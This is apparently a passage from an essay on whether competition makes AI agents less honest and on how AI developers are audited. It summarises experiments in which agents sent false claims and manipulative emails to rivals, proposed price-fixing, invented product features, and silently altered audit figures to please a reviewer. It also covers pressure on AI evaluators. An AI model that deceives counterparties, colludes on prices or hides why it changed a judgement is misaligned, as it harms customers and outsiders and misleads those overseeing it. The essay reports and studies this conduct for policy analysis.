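Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more realistic work. Usually four agents compete, each running a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices, and can see its rivals' prices and stock. The agents can also email each other and trade money or goods. They are told to run the business profitably and are given no instructions about deception or collusion.

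Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails that 13 leading models wrote during 20 of these simulated years. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

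A program checked the factual claims against the simulator's records, and its results are better evidence than a language model's opinion of an email. But a false claim isn't necessarily a lie. Most of the false claims were about past payments or deliveries of goods. The agents could look up payments in their bank records, and they had done so within the simulated day before 73% of the false payment claims.

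Li and colleagues also read summaries of the agents' reasoning. Summaries were available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and they found no confirmed intent to deceive in any of these. However, they found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 other emails that had looked innocent. Both counts are minimums because summaries leave out part of the reasoning, but carelessness could explain many of the false claims.

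More capable models didn't behave noticeably better or worse. Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by how much profit they made when running a business alone, and found almost no correlation with the share of misaligned emails (−0.07), though 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Stronger models weren't more likely to mislead weaker ones either. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and it differed more between versions from one developer than between developers.

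The odds of a misaligned email were 65% higher if the recipient had recently sent one to the agent. They were 58% higher when the agent was short of stock, though that result weakened when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect, but this test covered only 196 emails.

All the emails came from agents with rivals. Li and colleagues also had copies of the same models run a business alone, and these made an average profit of $3,076, compared with $1,447 for the agents with competitors. Rivalry therefore roughly halved profits, like the entry of new firms in the earlier reputation example. But they compared only business results such as profit and survival, so we don't know whether the agents were more honest without rivals.

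The false claims in these emails misled rival businesses, which were neither customers nor outsiders. The price-fixing proposals could have harmed the machines' customers, who had no part in the emails. But that harm would have come from agents trying to escape competition, whereas a rater that relaxes its standards is trying to win business.

### Closer rivals and invented product features

To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to change only the number of rivals and keep the model, the goods and the reward for sales the same. The New York data on vehicle tests, where garages with more rivals passed more cars, come closer to that than any of these three experiments.

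Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, varied how closely AI merchants competed. They built online markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted a listed feature as false if it wasn't in the product's full record.

Yang and colleagues could also vary how many products the merchants sold in direct competition. Merchants invented almost nothing about distinctive products but much more about products that their rivals also sold. They report no figures for this result, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Besides bringing rivals closer, greater overlap gives merchants another reason to invent features, because an accurate description can't make a listing stand out from a rival's listing for the same item. Competition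 may therefore harm honesty more in markets for standard goods.

Telling the merchants to be honest had a limited effect. Yang and colleagues tried six honesty instructions on four older models that they had also told to win at all costs. Between 43% and 93% of the features the merchants added were still false, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. The AI buyers were easy to mislead. When one of two listings for the same product included a single false feature, they preferred that listing at least 80% of the time.

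The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when buyers complained, which also reduced its sales. This penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour, but it worked when the researchers also used a short note after each drop to ask the merchant to reconsider what it had recently changed, and kept the lesson in its memory. The share of false features then fell by about 60 percentage points for two of the models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The note didn't mention honesty. The merchants had faced the expected loss in the reputation calculation from the time the penalty was introduced, but they responded only when something drew their attention to it.

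*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared a price war with two other pressures, high platform fees and financial distress. When only reputation restrained the sellers, they deceived buyers about equally under all three. Guarantees from sellers, which the study calls warrants, almost eliminated deception under the other two pressures but reduced it much less in a price war. This suggests that price competition can weaken a safeguard even if it doesn't make sellers more deceptive by itself.

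Models also differ in how they respond to competition. In *Toolflation* (2026), sellers running on five models repeatedly rewrote their descriptions of software tools for AI buyers. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. The sellers copied wording from the competitors that buyers chose most often, and their descriptions claimed more and more. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and most of the added claims were true, though the sellers never removed existing false claims. The gap between claims and evidence differed about tenfold between models, although all had the same incentive. A developer's choices in training could therefore matter as much as the market its agents work in.

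*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents bidding against each other deceived by default. When the researchers explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5 lied more but didn't win more often.

### An AI agent in the auditor's place

Most of these experiments made the agent a seller. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) instead had agents make judgements in an audit that outsiders would rely on. When a client hinted at a job in return for a favourable view, the agents recognised the hint as a threat to their independence, reported it, and did not change their judgement in the client's favour. The study therefore suggests using agents for judgements that a client is likely to contest.

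A job offer is a weak test, however, because a program has no career to advance. The firm that sells or uses the agent gains from keeping the client, and it can choose or train a model that clients like. When a colleague reviewing their work disagreed without offering evidence, the agents also reworked the figure to fit the reviewer's view, usually without mentioning the reviewer. At Andersen, the pressure from Enron reached the audit through the firm's partners. A partner who wanted to keep a client could influence an agent in the same way, and the agent's written reasoning might not show it.

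## What the cases share, and how far it holds for AI agents

Rivalry for clients went with more lenient judgements in some of these markets, and with stricter or more careful ones in others.

| Case | Who chooses | Who pays | What the payer wants | What outsiders can see | When errors show | What rivalry did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | Issuer, though S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public American bonds | Issuer | A higher grade | All published grades | At default, often years later | Grades seem to have become less informative where Fitch grew; whether they also rose is disputed |
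| Insurer ratings | Insurer | Insurer | Proof of strength | All published grades | At insolvency, often years later | The entrant was stricter |
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Bank | Bank | A larger AAA slice | Final grades, but not which agencies the bank turned down | When the housing market fell | Agencies probably went beyond their models to match rivals |
| Commercial mortgage securities after 2008 | Bank | Bank | A larger AAA slice | Final grades | Years later | S&P became more generous after losing clients, and new agencies were generous too |
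| Private letter ratings | Insurer or issuer | Insurer or issuer | A lower capital requirement | Almost nothing | At write-down or default | Unclear, because secrecy and capital rules also mattered |
| Audits by large firms | Committee of directors, since 2002 | Company | A clean opinion, but no scandal later | The opinion | At restatement or failure | Better audits, in the study with the best measure of rivalry |
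| Opinions on internal controls | Committee of directors | Company | A clean opinion | The opinion | Often never | More shopping for clean opinions |
| Car emissions tests | Car owner | Car owner | A pass | Nothing | Rarely | Each extra garage nearby turned about one failure in 80 into a pass |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Factory | Factory | Readings within the limit | Nothing | Only if someone measures again | Not tested, but false reports fell by about 80% under rules that took away the factory's choice |

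Rivalry did harm where most of these conditions held:

- The party that chooses the intermediary wants a lenient judgement. Strong insurers wanted a credible one, so a strict new agency could win them as clients.
- The client can easily leave. A bank could drop an agency from its next deal. Owners of luxury cars seldom changed garages, and rivalry didn't raise their pass rates.
- The judgement leaves room for leniency. Rivalry raised pass rates only for older cars, which were easier to cheat on.
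- Errors come to light late or never.
- Outsiders accept the judgement whatever they think of it, often because a rule refers to it.
- The intermediary has little reputation to lose, like a new rating agency or a small audit firm.

In all the clear cases of harm, whoever chose the evaluator gained from leniency, so this condition comes closest to being necessary. We can't tell from the table how much each of the other conditions matters, because they usually occur together.

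### Agents that vouch and agents that bargain

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to prepare a loan application, including drawing up the shop's accounts and answering the bank's questions. The owner chose the model, pays for it and wants the loan. The bank is an outsider to this arrangement and can check only some of the figures. If the agent overstates sales, the bank may not find out until two years later, when the shop stops paying. The bank's position is close to that of an investor who relies on a credit rating, and buyers who read product descriptions written by an agent are in a similar one.

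A rating agency claims to be independent, whereas the bank knows that the agent writing the loan application works for the applicant. The bank can therefore ignore the agent's praise. But if it marks down every sales figure because some are false, honest applicants pay higher interest.

Suppose the same agent haggles with a supplier. The supplier knows which side the agent is on, can refuse the deal, and may have an agent of its own. Nobody expects the shop's agent to reveal the highest price the shop would pay. If customers prefer agents that bargain hard and developers build them, the supplier earns less, but no one has abused its trust. The comparison with rating agencies is loose here, but it becomes close again when the agent claims that another supplier has offered the same goods for $9,000, because that is a factual statement the supplier can't check.

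### Which conditions hold for agents

Whether the customer wants leniency depends on the job. The shop owner gains from a flattering application, but a bank that buys an agent to check applications wants accurate results. Developers competing for the bank's business therefore have a reason to make their models better at catching false figures, though the same model may also work for the shop owner.

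An agent also has much more room for leniency when it describes a shop's prospects than when it reports a balance that the bank can compare with a statement. Errors in such descriptions will often surface late, if at all.

Outsiders are mostly still free to distrust agents, because few rules oblige anyone to accept an agent's statement the way capital rules oblige regulators to accept a rating. But a lender that processes thousands of applications automatically may take most of them at face value, and the AI buyers in the experiments described earlier were easily misled.

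The developer's reputation probably protects the bank less than the developer's size suggests. If the application turns out to be false, the bank will probably blame the shop, whose name is on it, and may never learn which model wrote it. The developer's reputation will suffer only if someone notices the same fault in many applications and connects them.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish and revise rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude gives weight to, from everyone else it deals with. Under it, Claude should treat the others with decency and care, should not deceive or harm them on a principal's behalf, and should almost never lie to anyone.

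This honesty rule doesn't fully cover the loan application. It applies to Claude's own sincere assertions, not to persuasive or fictional writing a user has asked for. Claude would break the rule by emailing the bank a false figure. But if it drafts a document that the owner sends, the question is mainly whether helping would cause harm, which leaves more to Claude's judgement.

The main honesty rule in the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec is that, by default, the model should not mislead the user. The Spec protects other people mostly through separate rules, such as those on illegal activity, privacy and the side effects of an agent's actions. A model following these rules could still have less explicit guidance than Claude has on what it owes the other side in a negotiation.

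Both sets of rules are voluntary, and no contract lets outsiders enforce either one. Written rules also don't guarantee good conduct. In the vending-machine simulation, a Claude model proposed fixing prices with a rival.

### One developer and millions of customers

An audit partner can make an exception for one important client without the firm's other clients noticing, but a developer that sells one model to everyone can't do this so easily. If the developer makes the model more willing to overstate sales, any journalist or rival can discover the change by asking the model to overstate a sales figure.

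That should discourage leniency, but a developer's size doesn't protect outsiders as DeAngelo thought an audit firm's did. A large audit firm risks many clients to please one, whereas a developer that loosens its model pleases many customers at once. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year, and a more compliant model would bring in another 3%, or $30 million, but carry an even chance of a scandal that drives away customers worth 10% of revenue. The expected loss is $50 million, so the stricter model is more profitable. If most customers didn't care about the scandal and only 4% of revenue were lost, the expected loss would be $20 million, and the compliant model would be more profitable. A developer ten times larger would face the same choice, because both the gain and the loss would grow tenfold.

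Developers can also make special versions for large customers, which exposes them to the audit partner's temptation to please a large client. And customers can retrain openly available models themselves, as El and Zou did in their experiment, so a developer's rules don't bind everyone who uses its models.

Agents are easier to check than people. An agent's software can record every message it sends, and an inspector can give a copy of the model the same task a thousand times with small changes. A tester could run thousands of loan applications in much less time than New York's officials needed to check garages. But the customer or the developer usually holds the records. Test results also may not predict what happens in real use, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, pointed out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is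 safe* (2026).

Easy switching can increase the pressure on an AI developer to please its customers. A company that changes auditors has to explain its business to a new firm, while a company that uses AI through a standard connection can often change models with little work. By DeAngelo's reasoning, easier switching should make an auditor more independent. But an AI developer has already paid to train its model, so when a customer leaves, the developer loses everything that customer was paying above the cost of running the model.

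There is little direct evidence that customers choose models for their willingness to mislead outsiders. The closest evidence is about flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI later disclosed that its trial comparisons had suggested users liked the update. The flattery put users at risk, not outsiders, so the case supports only the weaker claim that a developer guided by customers' approval can end up with a less honest model. Many business customers also have good reasons to avoid a model that lies on their behalf.

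### Remedies that could carry over

Gujarat's most important change, assigning the auditor, makes little sense for a bargaining agent, because people need to choose who represents them, as they choose their own lawyer. But assignment could work for whoever checks the agent's statements. A bank could require applicants' accounts to pass through a verification service that the bank selects, or that a trade body assigns at random, with all lenders sharing the cost. The agent could then fully favor the applicant, because the service would decide whether the agent's figures were right.

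Repeated checks carry over best, since copies of a model cost so much less than a second visit to a factory. Where nobody can check the facts, a marketplace can still use complaints. Yang and colleagues designed the penalty that they tested on AI merchants to work without knowing which claims were true. With their settings, a merchant's reputation falls each round by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

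if the complaint rate D is above 7.5%, and by nothing if it is lower. Here r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and c sets how severe the penalty is. The allowance protects honest merchants, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a merchant with no reputation loses 0.1c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. Trusted merchants lose more because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often. The figure of 3.6 comes from an assumption about how much less often. The method also depends on victims who know they were misled and have somewhere to complain, which excludes most people affected by pollution or price-fixing.

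Liability would give a developer something to lose even if the harm never damaged its reputation. El and Zou point out that the harm from deceptive AI usually falls on the public, and that companies answer for it only when a court finds them liable. Courts may soon clarify when companies are liable. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A misled bank would find it harder to prove whether the false figure came from the model or from the shop owner's instructions, unless it could get the records.

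A legal minimum, such as a ban on agents inventing facts, would stop developers from competing by going below it only if someone who doesn't depend on those developers checks that they comply. New York's garages were supposed to enforce a legal minimum, but they competed for customers by not enforcing it.

### Who will audit the AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most powerful models. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year, which it chooses and pays itself.

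The act tries to keep the auditor independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies. These rules prevent the crudest deals, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year, which was DeAngelo's concern.

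The act's audit provisions also don't stop a developer from shopping for an auditor by sounding out several before it picks one. Nor do they require it to disclose disagreements with an auditor it drops, as listed American companies must. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

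An audit firm judges a company's accounts by rules the company didn't write. Under the Illinois act, however, the auditor checks whether the developer has published the required information and followed its own safety framework, including the risk thresholds the developer set. A developer that promised little could therefore get a clean report, but it must publish the framework, so critics can see if its promises are weak.

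According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million. Even the larger penalty is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The act does not give people harmed by AI a right to sue, according to Legal Examiner.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without saying who must hire them. A law passed in September requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to join a public registry by 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the developer for a year afterwards. Under the law, "reasonable compensation" from the audited company is not by itself a conflict of interest. The auditor gives its report to that company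 and has no duty under this law to publish it. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how verification organisations can assess AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the agreement is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't identify the auditors. A committee of independent directors will receive the auditors' reports but, unlike a listed company's audit committee, doesn't have to appoint the auditors or set their pay.

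A panel of experts convened by Newsom went furthest, in recommendations published in November.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | State and public, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration by 2029 | Not specified | Audited company may pay | Audited company |
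| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Not specified | Committee of the developer's board |
| California panel | Proposal that needs legislation | Possibly the state | Developers | Regulators, without redactions |

The panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Licensed auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

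### Pressure on the evaluators

A few small organisations do most of this work now, and some already describe pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, recalls in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that other evaluators told her they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in".

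These evaluators fear losing access as much as money. An accountant can read a listed company's published accounts without its permission, but only the developer can let someone test an unreleased model. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think-tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund so that the industry doesn't repeat the mistakes of bond ratings. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The fund would solve only part of the problem, because a developer could still shut out a critical evaluator unless evaluators also had a right of access.

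The small number of clients makes an auditor more dependent on each one. Legal Examiner names five large developers that the Illinois act covers. An auditor that worked only for those five, for equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each, twice what the SEC allows a credit rating agency to get from a single client. A large accounting firm could stay below that limit, but it might also want to sell consulting to the same developers, as Andersen did to Enron.

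OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but either way, evaluators' work would be harder if employees were afraid to talk to them.

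More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as the developers' own safety staff and full control over what the groups publish. That control would keep a developer from shopping for a favourable evaluation by withholding the unfavourable reports.

### Critics and defenders

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects the new auditors to fail as the rating agencies did. His *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* argues that licensed verifiers would do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and cost. He adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they wouldn't bear most of the harm if something went wrong. Senator John Hickenlooper warned in 2024 that without clear standards companies would "just hire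 the cheapest third-party auditors" (Axios, *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, 2024), much as factories in Gujarat did.

Scholl also objects to random assignment as a remedy. Supporters of private verifiers want them to compete by inventing better tests, and a verifier that gets its clients by lottery has no such reason to improve. A partial answer may be to reward accuracy, as in the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors at random and paid the more accurate ones more. Regulators could do the same for AI tests that a second team can repeat. This would be much harder for judgements about whether a model might cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

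The defenders' best argument is that the alternative is often no outside check. Developers have mostly assessed their own models, and National Law Review argues that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, wants to separate technical findings from political decisions. Under his proposal, the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that fails to ensure the standards are met. That threat is credible only if other verifiers can take over the work, and punishing one of the four large audit firms was difficult because the others could not easily do so.

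Some criticism comes from people who favour audits. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, complains that the White House accord doesn't define independence or say who is qualified to assess a model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an evaluator could accept a narrow scope and customers could mistake its report for general approval. The gap she describes is real, though stricter qualifications would also help firms like hers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cautions that when audits are compulsory, companies that undergo them only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum.

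An older form of inspection gave the inspector a financial stake in the outcome. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses it as a model for AI and stresses that the founders created a trusted institution, but the insurance may have mattered as much. An inspector that has to pay for explosions loses money if it passes a bad boiler, even if the boiler's owner chose the inspector. An insurer could have the same incentive to inspect AI agents honestly for ordinary mistakes, such as false statements to a bank. Insurance is less suited to catastrophes, because they are too rare to price and could cost more than any insurer can pay.

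The new laws barely cover such ordinary mistakes. The Illinois act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that inflated the sales figures in thousands of loan applications would probably fall outside it. A voluntary scheme comes closer to covering such errors. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and a certification company, AIUC, have begun to offer a joint check of AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Frequent testing reveals errors sooner, but it doesn't change who picks the tester.
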